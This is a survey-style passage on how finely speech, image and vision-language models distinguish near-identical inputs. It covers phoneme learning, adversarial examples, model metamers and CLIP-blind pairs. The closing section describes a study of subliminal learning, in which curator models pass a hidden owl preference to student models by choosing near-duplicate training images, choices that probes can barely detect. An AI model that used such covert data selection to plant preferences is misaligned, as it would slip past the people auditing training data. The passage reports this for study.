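The score for how well the representations matched basic acoustic measurements matured first, rising steeply in the first 10,000 steps. Around then, most of the other scores overtook those of a comparison model trained on recordings without speech. The scores for parts of speech matured at about 25,000 steps, and those for grammatical links between words at about 50,000. In Wav2Vec2 and first-round HuBERT, the scores for phones, syllables and words matured at roughly the same time, between those for acoustics and grammar. In second-round HuBERT, all the curves were closer together. Both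 rounds of HuBERT predict cluster numbers, so the difference probably came from the change in the clusters rather than the type of task.

The order in which the models learn sounds and words does little to explain how finely they specify words. If phones and words develop together, the models probably do not build words from a finished set of sounds. Two earlier studies, by Khorrami and colleagues and by Orhan and colleagues, did find phonemes before words, but with some overlap. Even without overlap, this order would not show that learning phonemes made learning words possible. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest testing this by suppressing one kind of structure during training and seeing whether another still emerges. Their word score also does not isolate pairs of words that differ in a single sound, so a model could form good clusters for most words while "ball" and "gall" overlapped.

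### Inherited and constructed distinctions

Speech models learn some distinctions with hardly any training. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 on 960 hours of English audiobooks. They fitted probes to every layer at checkpoints from 100 to 650,000 updates. The table gives the probes' F1 scores in the best layer. F1 combines missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 1.

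| Property | After 100 updates | HuBERT at the end | wav2vec 2.0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries between phones | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| High or low pitch for that speaker | about 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Position of word stress | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Identity of the phoneme | about 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

After 100 updates, the network's weights were still close to their random starting values, but the probes could already detect many phone boundaries. These boundaries often coincide with abrupt changes in the sound, which even a nearly untrained network preserves, so the distinction is *inherited* from the signal. Phoneme identity is largely *constructed* during training, since the probes could identify phonemes well only after many more updates.

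The rows are not directly comparable. Guessing scores about 0.5 on high versus low pitch but about 0.03 on 38 phonemes, so phoneme identity had more room to improve. Its early score of 0.18 also shows that it is partly inherited. Tanibata and colleagues rely more on the finding that phoneme identity moved to different layers. In HuBERT it was easiest to read from layer 5 after 250,000 updates of the first round, and from layer 9 after 250,000 updates of the second. The two rounds started separately and differed only in the cluster numbers the model had to predict, so longer training cannot explain the move. Between the two final checkpoints, the average score rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in the last three layers and hardly changed in the first three. Someone who ran a perturbation test on only one layer throughout training could mistake such a move for a gain or a loss in the whole model.

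The researchers tested whether models learn the melody of speech before its individual sounds, as infants arguably do, but did not find that order. The models learned phone boundaries early and phoneme identity late, though both are properties of individual sounds. The order seemed to depend on how directly a property could be read from the acoustic signal, which agrees with the findings on Dutch.

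A speech model may learn sounds mostly by learning to ignore differences. The physical difference between "b" and "g" is already in the recording, but each consonant also varies with the speaker and the neighbouring vowel, and the model has to learn that these variants belong together. An early checkpoint's representation could therefore move a long way when "ball" becomes "gall", and just as far when the speaker changes. Training could then raise the ratio R by reducing the movement for the matched control, even if the movement for the changed consonant stayed the same.

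To separate the two contributions, a researcher can subtract a baseline:

constructed part = score of the trained model − score of the baseline

The meaning of the difference depends on the baseline. An untrained network controls for whatever the architecture passes on from the signal. A network trained on non-speech sounds also controls for general learning about sound, and one trained on another language controls for general learning about speech. De Heer Kloots and colleagues used the second of these baselines.

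The "b" in "ball" and the "g" in "gall" may be among the harder consonants even late in training. Both are plosives, sounds made by stopping the air completely and then releasing it. In HuBERT, the plosives' average F1 was 0.69 at the end of the first round and 0.71 at the end of the second, the lowest of any class. Affricates such as "ch" gained 0.18 and reached 0.78. These averages do not show whether the probe confused "b" with "g" or with some other sound.

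### Native-language effects with little speech

Some effects of experience appear after far less speech than the hundreds of hours these models learned from. At six to eight months, American and Japanese infants are about equally good at telling the English "r" from "l", but by ten to twelve months the Americans are better. The usual explanation is that the American infants have learned two phonetic categories, each about as long as a consonant or vowel and covering its different pronunciations. *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories* (Schatz, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a simpler kind of learning would produce the same effect.

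They trained separate models on American English and Japanese, using about 19.5 hours of read speech or about nine hours of spontaneous speech. The input was a list of 39 numbers describing the sound every 10 milliseconds, without marked boundaries or labels. The models treated these lists as coming from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. For a moment of sound x, the representation was the list of probabilities that x came from each cluster k:

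rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Sₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Sⱼ)

πₖ is the cluster's share of the training moments, and N is a bell-shaped density with centre μₖ and spread Sₖ. The sum runs over all clusters, so the probabilities add up to 1. Training sets the shares, centres and spreads to the values that make the recorded speech most probable.

Schatz and colleagues then ran ABX tests on 1,295 contrasts between sounds. For 81.7% of them, a model trained on the language the contrast came from made fewer errors than one trained on the other language. The English models were much better than the Japanese ones at distinguishing "r" from "l". As expected, they had no such advantage for "w" and "y", as in "wet" and "yet", which adult speakers of both languages can distinguish. The gap for "r" and "l" appeared reliably with just one hour of training speech and widened with more.

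However, the clusters were too fine to be phonetic categories. There were at least ten times as many clusters as phonemes in the language, and each was active for about a quarter of a phoneme's duration. When one speaker repeated a word ten times, the model used on average about two different representations for the middle of the same sound. With ten speakers, it used about three. The model had therefore not learned which recordings contain the same sound. The ABX score does not reveal this because it depends only on which recording is closer. The study tested only how well the model discriminates sounds, so it does not show how finely such a learner would represent a word.

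The training speech was also cleaner than what infants hear. Schatz and colleagues could not find home recordings of sufficient quality, so they used recordings of adults made with good microphones close to the speaker. This may matter because, in an earlier experiment, a different network's ability to distinguish foreign sounds declined, as it does in infants, when the training speech was clean, but not when it was noisy speech addressed to children. Koga and colleagues cite that experiment in the critical-period study described below.

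### Learning sounds and words together

STELA, the model that prefers "camp" to "pamp" a little more often than chance, extends this approach to words. *ProsAudit, a prosodic benchmark for self-supervised speech models* (2023) describes its two networks. The first learns by predicting upcoming sound, and the second is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. Neither network receives phonemes, words or the boundaries between them. Lavechin and colleagues trained separate English and French versions on audiobooks. *Analysing the Impact of Audio Quality on the Use of Naturalistic Long-Form* (2023) lists the amounts of audio, which doubled at each step from 50 hours to 3,200.

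After the longest training, STELA scored above chance on both the ABX and spot-the-word tests, so a model can begin to learn word forms without first having a set of phonemes. The trained model may still contain categories. *Simulating Early Phonetic and Word Learning Without Linguistic Categories* reports an analysis of what STELA had learned, suggesting that categories may emerge at the end of learning. The "without" in the title means that the learner doesn't need categories to start.

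STELA's much higher score on ABX than on spot-the-word does not show whether it learns sounds before words, because spot-the-word also requires familiarity with the word. Neither test measures how far STELA's representation of "camp" moves when the word's first sound changes, so neither measures specificity.

### Why better discrimination does not prove categories

In *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021) argue that an infant who gets better at telling two native sounds apart has not necessarily learned two categories. Learning may instead stretch some dimensions of the space in which the infant compares sounds and compress others, without dividing that space into categories. They call this *perceptual space learning*. Keeping only the dimensions along which speech varies most would by itself make some pairs of sounds easier to distinguish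 and others harder.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a synthesiser produces six recordings that change from "rock" to "lock" in five equal acoustic steps, and that distances add up along the series. One trained model places neighbouring recordings 0.04 apart throughout. Another places them 0.02 apart, except at the middle step, where the distance is 0.12. In both models the clear "rock" and the clear "lock" are 0.20 apart, and an ABX test on those two words might well give the same score. Only the second model has a sharp change in the middle. The ratio R captures this if the matched control is a step of equal acoustic size on one side of the boundary:

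R = d(step across the boundary) / d(step on one side of it)

R is 1 in the first model and 6 in the second. Psychologists look for the same pattern in listeners, a peak in discrimination near the boundary between two sounds. Feldman and colleagues treat the peak as a sign that sounds form tight clusters, which is a weaker claim than that listeners know two categories. Asking listeners to name each sound gives more direct evidence. If they switch abruptly from one name to the other, and rely more on some acoustic cues than on others, they probably have categories.

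The claim that infants are only reshaping a space would be weakened if peaks and naming boundaries sharpened during the first year, alongside the changes in discrimination. Most of the evidence suggests that they don't. The few studies that tested infants' categorisation directly found very gradual boundaries. These grow steeper between ages three and seven, and some still differ from adults' after that. A pooled analysis of English-learning infants found no evidence that the peak for voicing, the difference between "b" and "p", sharpens in the first year. The peak is present at one month, and other animals have it too, so it may come from the auditory system rather than from learning a language. One study of French-learning infants did find a change between four and eight months in the direction that category learning predicts.

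Infants' ability to generalise is harder for Feldman and colleagues to explain. After learning to turn their heads when one sound changes to another, infants can do the same with new speakers, which suggests that they already know the speaker is irrelevant. But they are shown a moving toy each time they turn correctly. At first they also turn when the speaker or pitch changes, and they do this less as the session goes on, so they may be learning the categories during the experiment.

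Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that no direct evidence yet shows perceptual space learning in infants, and they do not claim to have ruled out early categories. If they are right, Stager and Werker's results with 14-month-olds are less puzzling, because infants could hear the difference between "bih" and "dih" without having two categories to use when storing a new word. The question is easier to settle for models, because a researcher can run the six-recording test at every checkpoint and see whether R grows. The checkpoint studies of Dutch and English did not use such a series of recordings.

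### Words from phoneme transcripts

Some language models receive the sound categories from the start, because they read speech as a string of phoneme symbols with the spaces between words removed. "b" and "g" are different inputs before any training, and the main task left is to learn which strings are words. Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *IPA CHILDES & G2P+*, trained such models on transcripts of American English speech around children, leaving out what the children said. They varied the size of the model and the amount of text.

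At every model size, more training data raised the BabySLM lexical score, which measures how often a model prefers a real word to a nonword. With only 300,000 phonemes of data, the second-smallest model did best, probably because larger ones memorised the small sample. Goriely and Buttery also cite two earlier results. A recurrent network trained on 1.2 million words scored 75.2, where chance is 50, and a larger transformer from *From Babble to Words* (2024) scored 87.8 after 100 million words. These models also differ in architecture and type of training text, so the 12.6-point gap can't be attributed to the amount of data alone.

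Even the lower of these scores is well above the 63% that STELA reached on spot-the-word. The tests used different words, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that much of the difficulty in learning words from audio comes from grouping varied recordings of the same sound, because a transcript removes that variation. A high lexical score does not guarantee that a model detects small differences in sound. One BabySLM pair contrasts "rulers" with "mukers", which differ in two consonants, so a model that missed one of the changes could still prefer the real word.

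Symbols also give a model no information about which sounds are alike. At the input, "b" is as different from "p" as from "ee", so the model has to learn which phonemes are similar from the phonemes that appear around them. Goriely and Buttery trained models on about 500,000 words in each of 11 languages and probed them for phonetic features. In every language, the most successful probe was for a feature that roughly separates vowels from consonants. No probe could detect the feature that separates stops such as "t" from affricates such as "ch", which depends partly on timing that a transcript leaves out.

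### When the second language comes late

The order in which a model hears its training data may also affect which sounds it distinguishes. People who start a second language in childhood usually end up with better pronunciation and grammar than those who start later, and people who stop hearing their first language early are more likely to forget it. Researchers call these critical-period effects. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) looks for these effects in HuBERT, using recordings of speech to children in English, Japanese and French.

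Researchers trained a model on a first language and saved ten checkpoints, from 5,000 to 120,000 steps. They trained each checkpoint for another 120,000 steps, either on a second language alone or on both languages mixed. They used 106.5 hours of speech per language when pairing English with Japanese, and 81.6 hours per language when pairing English with French. They then tested the models on 2,214 English ABX trials, in which a recording x must be matched to one of two others, a and b. The recordings were strings of three sounds, and a and b differed only in the middle sound, as in "dig" and "dog". A different person spoke x.

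Models that started English later did as well as those that started earlier, or better. When models learned English first and then trained only on the second language, those with more English training lost more of their accuracy. Both results are the opposite of the critical-period effects seen in humans. Koga and colleagues conclude that statistical learning alone does not produce such effects, which they consider consistent with an innate cause in humans.

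The first result may have a simpler explanation. A model that started English later had trained more in total. It also learned English by predicting clusters taken from its own first-language checkpoint, and a later checkpoint may have supplied better clusters. The work on HuBERT's two rounds shows how much such clusters can matter.

Earlier training did have an effect, since no model trained on English second matched one trained on English alone, even though both had 120,000 steps of English. Koga and colleagues caution that the extra round of cluster prediction may partly explain the gap. Like Schatz and colleagues, they measured only discrimination, so the experiment does not show whether a late start makes a model represent words less precisely. A late start could bring "dig" and "dog" closer together without lowering the ABX score.

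## Near-identical images

A photograph has no natural smallest change comparable to replacing one segment of a spoken word. A researcher can alter one pixel or all of them, slightly or drastically, and needs a measure of distance before calling two images nearly the same. The choice of measure matters because an edit that changes the pixels only a little may turn one object into another, while a much larger change may go unnoticed.

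Research on this began with image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list, such as the thousand categories in the ImageNet photo collection. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too faint for people to see could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Researchers call such altered pictures *adversarial examples*, and for several years they concentrated on this kind of error.

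### Two kinds of adversarial example

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, drew attention to the opposite error. Let D(x) be the label that the network gives to an image x, and o(x) the label that an "oracle" gives, in practice a person. If x* is an altered version of x, their two kinds of adversarial example are

perturbation-based: D(x*) ≠ D(x) and D(x*) ≠ o(x*)

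invariance-based: D(x*) = D(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

A perturbation-based edit is usually too faint to change what the picture shows, so the flipped answer is a case of over-sensitivity. An invariance-based example is a case of over-invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues also apply the invariance-based definition inside the network, where a layer's activations, rather than the label, must stay the same.

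The same picture can be perturbation-based or invariance-based, depending on the input it was made from. Suppose a network labels a picture of a cat "dog". The picture is perturbation-based if someone made it by retouching a cat photograph that the network had labelled correctly, and invariance-based if someone made it by turning a picture of a dog into one of a cat. The finished picture doesn't show which input it came from, so anyone reporting a perturbation test has to state the starting input.

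To find out how much a network can ignore, Jacobsen and colleagues built one that can run backwards. An ordinary classifier discards information on the way to its answer. Theirs produces as many numbers as it receives, and every possible output corresponds to exactly one image. The network uses the first thousand numbers, z_s, as scores for the thousand labels and ignores the rest, z_n. They took the scores from image A and the ignored numbers from image B, and computed

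x_new = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B)

where F⁻¹ is the network in reverse. The new image looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as A for all thousand labels. It was not an unusually weak classifier. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, against 30.4% for ResNet18, a standard network of the time. A slower method, which adjusts an image step by step, produced much the same failure in an ordinary network.

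These images show that the network's output can depend on very little of what people see. They do not show how fine its distinctions are, because they differ everywhere from the originals. A simpler experiment showed that the rest of the information was still in the network. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network of this type to classify points by which of two spheres, one inside the other, they came from. It classified every point correctly, but they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the network did not use for its answer, did not make this mistake. A probe can therefore find a distinction that the output does not reflect.

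Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Once a few cues are enough to predict the labels, the objective does not reward the network for using others. This resembles the case of the recogniser that could ignore whether "lips" ended in [s] or [z]. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while training the network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the label into the scores.

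### When protection against small changes goes too far

The common defence against perturbation-based examples is *adversarial training*. For each training image, an algorithm searches within a set distance ε for the edit that most misleads the network, and the network then learns to give the edited image the original label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* how this can make over-invariance worse.

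Their argument starts from the smallest edit that makes people see something else:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : o(x + Δ) is a different, recognisable label }

Here Δ is the change to the pixels and ‖Δ‖ is its size. Pixel distance does not follow human judgement, so some edits larger than ε* leave the label unchanged, and no single value of ε suits every edit. If ε is at or below ε*, training never covers these larger edits, and the network may still change its answer on them. If ε is above ε*, the permitted edits include one that turns a 3 into a 5, and training teaches the network to keep answering "3".

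A measure of distance that placed every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label would remove the dilemma. It would also make perfect classification possible, because each image could be given the label of its nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the original task.

They tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which researchers had trained strongly robust networks. For each digit, an algorithm looked for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to build the edit. In one case the algorithm turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. A second version of the attack could change every pixel, but each only by a limited amount.

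Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with untouched digits. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. Changing a small number of pixels succeeded for 55 of 100 digits. Changing every pixel by up to 0.3, where 1 is the difference between black and white, succeeded for 21, and a limit of 0.4 succeeded for 37. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, 88% of the edits succeeded.

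The table covers only edits that changed most people's answer, and shows how often several networks gave the new label people chose. On untouched digits, every network gave the same label as people 99% of the time.

| Network | Few pixels changed | Every pixel, up to 0.3 | Every pixel, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
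| Trained against changes limited in total straight-line distance | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The 0% is the clearest result, because the attack stayed within the limit that the network had trained against. Even the undefended network was often wrong, so adversarial training worsened an existing error. The networks did better on the larger edits in the last column than on those in the middle one because, when two edits both change what people see, the smaller one is less likely to change a network's answer.

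A mathematical proof showed that, for 87% of test digits, another network would keep its correct answer if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had edited within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it matched their labels on 12%. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the same answer in cases where the answer should have changed.

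Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing values of ε and found that over-invariance grew with ε. A network trained against changes of up to 0.2 gains very little protection against larger changes, yet theirs was already more vulnerable than an undefended network to edits of 0.3 and above.

Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are all centred and upright, so a crude cue can work well. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in this collection, and still does so after changes of 0.4. A network that relies on such cues scores highly until someone edits the shape. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but networks trained on them to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

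The same difficulty affects the matched controls that perturbation tests depend on. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise across the picture that is too faint for people to see. The two edits are equally large when measured in pixels. Using the noise as the control would make the test too easy, since a high ratio R would show only that the model reacts more to a pineapple than to invisible noise. Replacing the bird with another goldfinch would be a harder control.

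### Different images, same activations

A researcher can also run a perturbation test in reverse, holding the representation fixed and seeing how much the input can change. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this for networks that process images and sounds. In colour vision, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical to people. A *model metamer* is an input that produces nearly the same activations as another input at a chosen layer.

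To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activations for a natural image at one layer. They then fed the network random noise and adjusted the noise many times, keeping the network's weights fixed, to bring the activations closer to the recorded ones. They kept the result only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of two random images match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original. Because each layer of these networks computes its values from earlier layers, a match at one layer carries through to all later ones.

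If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should be able to recognise its metamers. Participants sorted metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. They recognised those from early layers, but their accuracy fell in later layers and was near chance at the last ones. Many late metamers looked like noise, although the networks recognised them as easily as the original photographs. Accuracy fell in the same way for metamers from two networks that identify spoken words. Participants chose from 793 words, and the late metamers sounded like noise.

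Feather and colleagues asked participants to name the object rather than say whether the metamer and the original looked the same. People can tell two pictures apart by any visible detail, even one irrelevant to what the pictures show, so even a network with human-like invariances would have failed a same-or-different test.

Training with labels did not cause the failure, since networks trained without labels produced similar results. Image networks also tend to judge by texture instead of shape, but this did not explain the failure either. Networks whose training had reduced this tendency produced metamers that were just as hard to recognise.

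Adversarial training helped, while training on random noise of the same size did not. Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training increased over-invariance, but they searched close to each digit, whereas a metamer can lie anywhere in the space of images. Their networks were also trained against edits large enough to change what the digit was, while networks for natural photographs are trained against edits that are usually too small to replace an object. For example, a robust network in a later study was trained against edits of up to 3 in straight-line pixel distance. Replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple took an edit of 19, though this comparison assumes that both studies scaled pixels the same way. Adversarial training may therefore remove some distant errors while adding nearby ones, and it should add more nearby errors as ε grows.

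More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two networks that resisted adversarial examples equally well and found that people recognised one network's metamers much more easily. So a good result on perturbation-based examples is weak evidence of how much a network ignores.

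### Quirks of one network or of many

Feather and colleagues found that people tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did too. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences between images that other networks don't, beyond those the task requires it to ignore. If so, an image that matches the original's activations in several networks at once should be easier to recognise, because it can differ from the original only in ways that all of those networks ignore.

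Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by adjusting each image for ten steps with one network, then ten with the next, and so on in rotation. Metamers made with four convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches, were recognisable even when made from late layers, but those made with four transformers, which relate all parts of an image to each other, were not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks still often failed to recognise. This suggests that networks of the same type can share a blind spot, so agreement among several models does not prove that they ignore the right things.

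Lukas and colleagues used other networks and automatic measures of image quality as judges, with no human participants. Their "late" layer was also only 80% of the way through each network, while Feather and colleagues found the worst results at the very end. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that excessive invariance extends beyond images and sounds to networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links.

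In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) asked what kinds of image change a network tolerates. They took one output unit, such as the unit for "cup", and tried to keep its activation steady while moving the image as far as possible from a starting picture. When they measured distance in pixels, the images changed mainly in brightness and contrast. When they measured it in a middle layer, texture and colour changed most, and in a deep layer the search produced new viewpoints or several objects instead of one.

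Ignoring some of these changes is correct, since a cup seen from the side is still a cup. To find out which changes went too far, Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort the images into 12 categories. People recognised images from an adversarially trained network more often than images from a standard one, but the gap shrank as the search moved to deeper layers, because images from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise and those from the standard network became easier.

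That decline may depend on the measure of distance used in training. A network trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, rather than on total straight-line distance, showed no such decline when other networks trained in the same way were used as judges. The search was also looser than a search for metamers. In an adversarially trained network, the output unit's activation fell by 34% on average when the search measured distance in pixels. The images came from a generator trained on natural pictures, which probably kept them from becoming the noise that Feather and colleagues obtained.

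### The smallest visible difference

Metamers show how much two images can differ while a network treats them alike. The just-noticeable difference is the opposite limit, the smallest difference an observer can detect between two images. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) measured it in people, using a network only to determine how to change each image.

The researchers began with an adversarially trained network and summarised the activity of an early, a middle and a late layer by recording which filters in each tended to be active together. They used 1,000 photographs to find the three components that accounted for most of the variation in each layer. They could then change a picture in either direction along each component, which gave 18 directions of change. On every trial, participants saw the original and the altered picture for a fifth of a second each, then reported which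 of the two a third picture matched. A computer made the next change larger or smaller depending on their answers until it found the threshold for telling the two pictures apart.

People were less sensitive to changes based on the early layer than to those based on the late one. Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that human vision and the network agree less about simple features, such as fine texture, than about complex ones. The steps along each component are scaled to how much natural photographs vary, which makes layers easier to compare, but a different summary of each layer's activity might give different thresholds. Like any just-noticeable difference, the thresholds measure whether people can see a change, not whether it affects what the image means.

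This test is an ABX test, but not the one used on speech models. There, x was a new recording of the same word, often by another speaker. Here it is an exact copy of one of the two pictures. The change would make the test useless for most networks. A network without randomness gives identical pictures identical representations, so

d(a, x) = 0 and d(b, x) > 0

whenever b produces any difference at all in the representation. The network would be right every time, however tiny the change, and its just-noticeable difference would be close to zero. People have thresholds partly because their perception and memory are noisy. To get a meaningful threshold from a network, a researcher has to add variation that does not matter, for example by cropping or relighting each picture at random, and then ask how large a change must be to stand out against it. The threshold then depends on how much variation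 the researcher adds, just as R depends on the control.

### Photographs that CLIP confuses

A vision-language model connects pictures with text. CLIP, one of the most widely used, has one encoder for images and one for text, and was trained on pictures and captions from the web. Training moves each picture's embedding toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The general content of a scene is usually enough to pick out the right caption, so training does little to make the image encoder record details such as which way a dog is facing.

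In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues looked for photographs on which this causes trouble. They compared CLIP with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, and searched for pairs of photographs that were close together in CLIP's embedding space but far apart in DINOv2's. They called these *CLIP-blind pairs*. The distance in DINOv2's space was evidence that the two pictures differed, but it could not show that the difference mattered, so the researchers inspected the pairs themselves and wrote questions about what they saw.

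One of the resulting benchmarks, MMVP-VLM, covers nine types of visual detail, including orientation, quantity, colour, viewpoint and written text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, describe how it works. Each type has 15 pairs of photographs, and each photograph has its own caption. A model gets credit for a pair only if it assigns both photographs to the right captions. If each photograph goes to the caption with the more similar embedding, the pair is correct when

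cos(u₁, t₁) > cos(u₁, t₂) and cos(u₂, t₂) > cos(u₂, t₁)

where u₁ and u₂ are the embeddings of the photographs and t₁ and t₂ those of their captions.

Scoring whole pairs prevents a model from doing well by always giving the same answer. It also explains why a model can score below the 25% expected from random guessing. When u₁ and u₂ are almost identical, the model will nearly always choose the same caption for both photographs, so one of its two answers must be wrong. A standard version of the original CLIP, ViT-L/14, scored 19.3%, or 26 of the 135 pairs.

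The researchers chose these pairs because they are close together in CLIP's embedding space, so this figure does not estimate how often CLIP confuses photographs in ordinary use. The selection also complicates comparisons between models. If two models each confuse 5% of all pairs, but not the same ones, the first would score 0% on a benchmark built only from its own failures, while the second could score close to 100% without being any better overall. Part of a newer model's lead over the original CLIP may therefore come from making different errors rather than fewer.

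### Recovering the missing detail

Li and colleagues tried to make CLIP record more detail without new captions. They used unCLIP, an image generator designed to reconstruct a picture from its CLIP embedding. Details that CLIP has not recorded tend to come out wrong, so errors in the reconstruction show what is missing. They kept the generator fixed and trained CLIP's image encoder to produce embeddings that led to more accurate reconstructions.

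| Version of CLIP ViT-L/14 | Score on MMVP-VLM | Pairs correct, out of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 26 |
| DIVA | 25.9% | 35 |
| GenHancer | 31.9% | 43 |
| un²CLIP | 32.6% | 44 |

DIVA and GenHancer also use image generators to improve CLIP. GenHancer and un²CLIP differ by only one pair, which is no basis for preferring either. Although un²CLIP has a higher average than the original model, it did worse on orientation and direction, where its score fell from two of 15 pairs to none. On quantity, the score rose from three to four. With 15 pairs per type, such changes are too small to interpret with confidence, but they show that a model can gain specificity overall without gaining it for every kind of detail.

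The improvement probably doesn't come just from changing the model that the benchmark was built against. When Li and colleagues inserted an extra, randomly initialised layer between the encoder and the generator and trained it along with the encoder, the score fell to 16.3%.

Another variant shows that recording a detail is not enough. When Li and colleagues trained the generator together with the encoder, reconstruction was marginally better than with the fixed generator, and the generated pictures looked as good or slightly better, but the score fell from 32.6% to 27.4%. They attribute the drop to the image embeddings drifting away from the space they had shared with the captions, so the detail may have been present in a form that no longer matched the text. Some errors could also come from CLIP's text encoder, which has its own weaknesses, such as its handling of negation. A probe trained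 only on image embeddings could test whether the two photographs were distinguishable without the captions.

A similar question arises for multimodal language models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model that answers in words. If such a system answers incorrectly, the encoder may have lost the detail, or the language model may have failed to use it. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues tested leading systems of early 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, on questions about CLIP-blind pairs. A system got credit for a pair only if both answers were correct, and all the systems struggled. These results predate several generations of models, so they do not describe current systems.

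Li and colleagues give more direct evidence of how much the encoder contributes to the errors. They replaced the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal model built on CLIP, with their improved version. The model's score on these questions rose from 24.7% to 31.3%, so the original encoder accounted for at least some of the errors. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture, the gains were about one percentage point. The experiment does not show which component causes the remaining errors. To find out, a researcher would have to probe the encoder on the pairs that the full system gets wrong and count how many it separates.

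### Training on near-duplicates

CLIP-blind pairs differ in ways that matter to people but barely affect CLIP. Conversely, in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision–Language Models* (October 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues found that differences with no meaning for people can influence what a model learns. They studied *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a preference to another through training data that contain no mention of it.

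They made eight versions of each of 8,000 photographs. The versions differed only by a crop of up to 2% at each edge, a change of up to 3% in brightness and contrast, a slight colour shift and a little image compression. In a sample of the photographs, CLIP embeddings of different versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.974. The selection and training then went as follows:

- Kim and colleagues trained several copies of a model to answer "owl" whenever a question offered a choice of eight animals. These copies acted as curators. Neutral curators learned to name all eight animals equally often.
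- For each photograph, the curators chose the version that made its human-written caption most probable. The captions stayed the same, and the instruction did not mention owls.
- Fresh copies of the original model, the students, trained on the chosen versions with their captions.
- The students then answered questions without any image, such as which of eight animals they would choose to guard an imaginary castle.

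To measure the preference, Kim and colleagues used

r = log P(owl) − log(average P of the other seven animals)

and compared students of owl-preferring curators with students of neutral ones. In Qwen3-VL the difference was 0.362, which means that "owl" became about 1.4 times as probable relative to the average alternative. Two sets of neutral curators produced students that differed by only 0.008. The other three models also shifted towards owls, by 0.089 to 0.326, though their neutral students varied more. Other experiments shifted students towards camels, oak trees and Ronald Reagan.

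The effect on actual answers was usually slight. The share of owl answers rose from 28.6% to 39.1% in Qwen3-VL, but by between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points in the other models. When the questions did not list the eight animals, owl answers did not rise consistently. The result for Qwen3-VL was replicated with new photographs and new curators, while Qwen2.5-VL did not meet the researchers' criterion on another set of photographs.

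A classifier had great difficulty detecting the choices that caused this. Kim and colleagues trained probes to predict which type of curator had chosen a version, using either its CLIP embedding or the edits applied to it. For two of the models, the probes' accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. It was 54.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 59.7% for Qwen3-VL. The size of the effect did not follow the probes' accuracy either. Gemma 4 shifted almost as much as Qwen3-VL, although the probes for Gemma 4 did no better than chance.

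One way to make sense of this is that a probe judges one image at a time, while training adds up the influence of thousands. Suppose, as a simplification, that each chosen image pushes the student towards owls by a small average amount δ, with independent random variation of size σ. For n images, the combined push relative to its random variation is

√n × δ/σ

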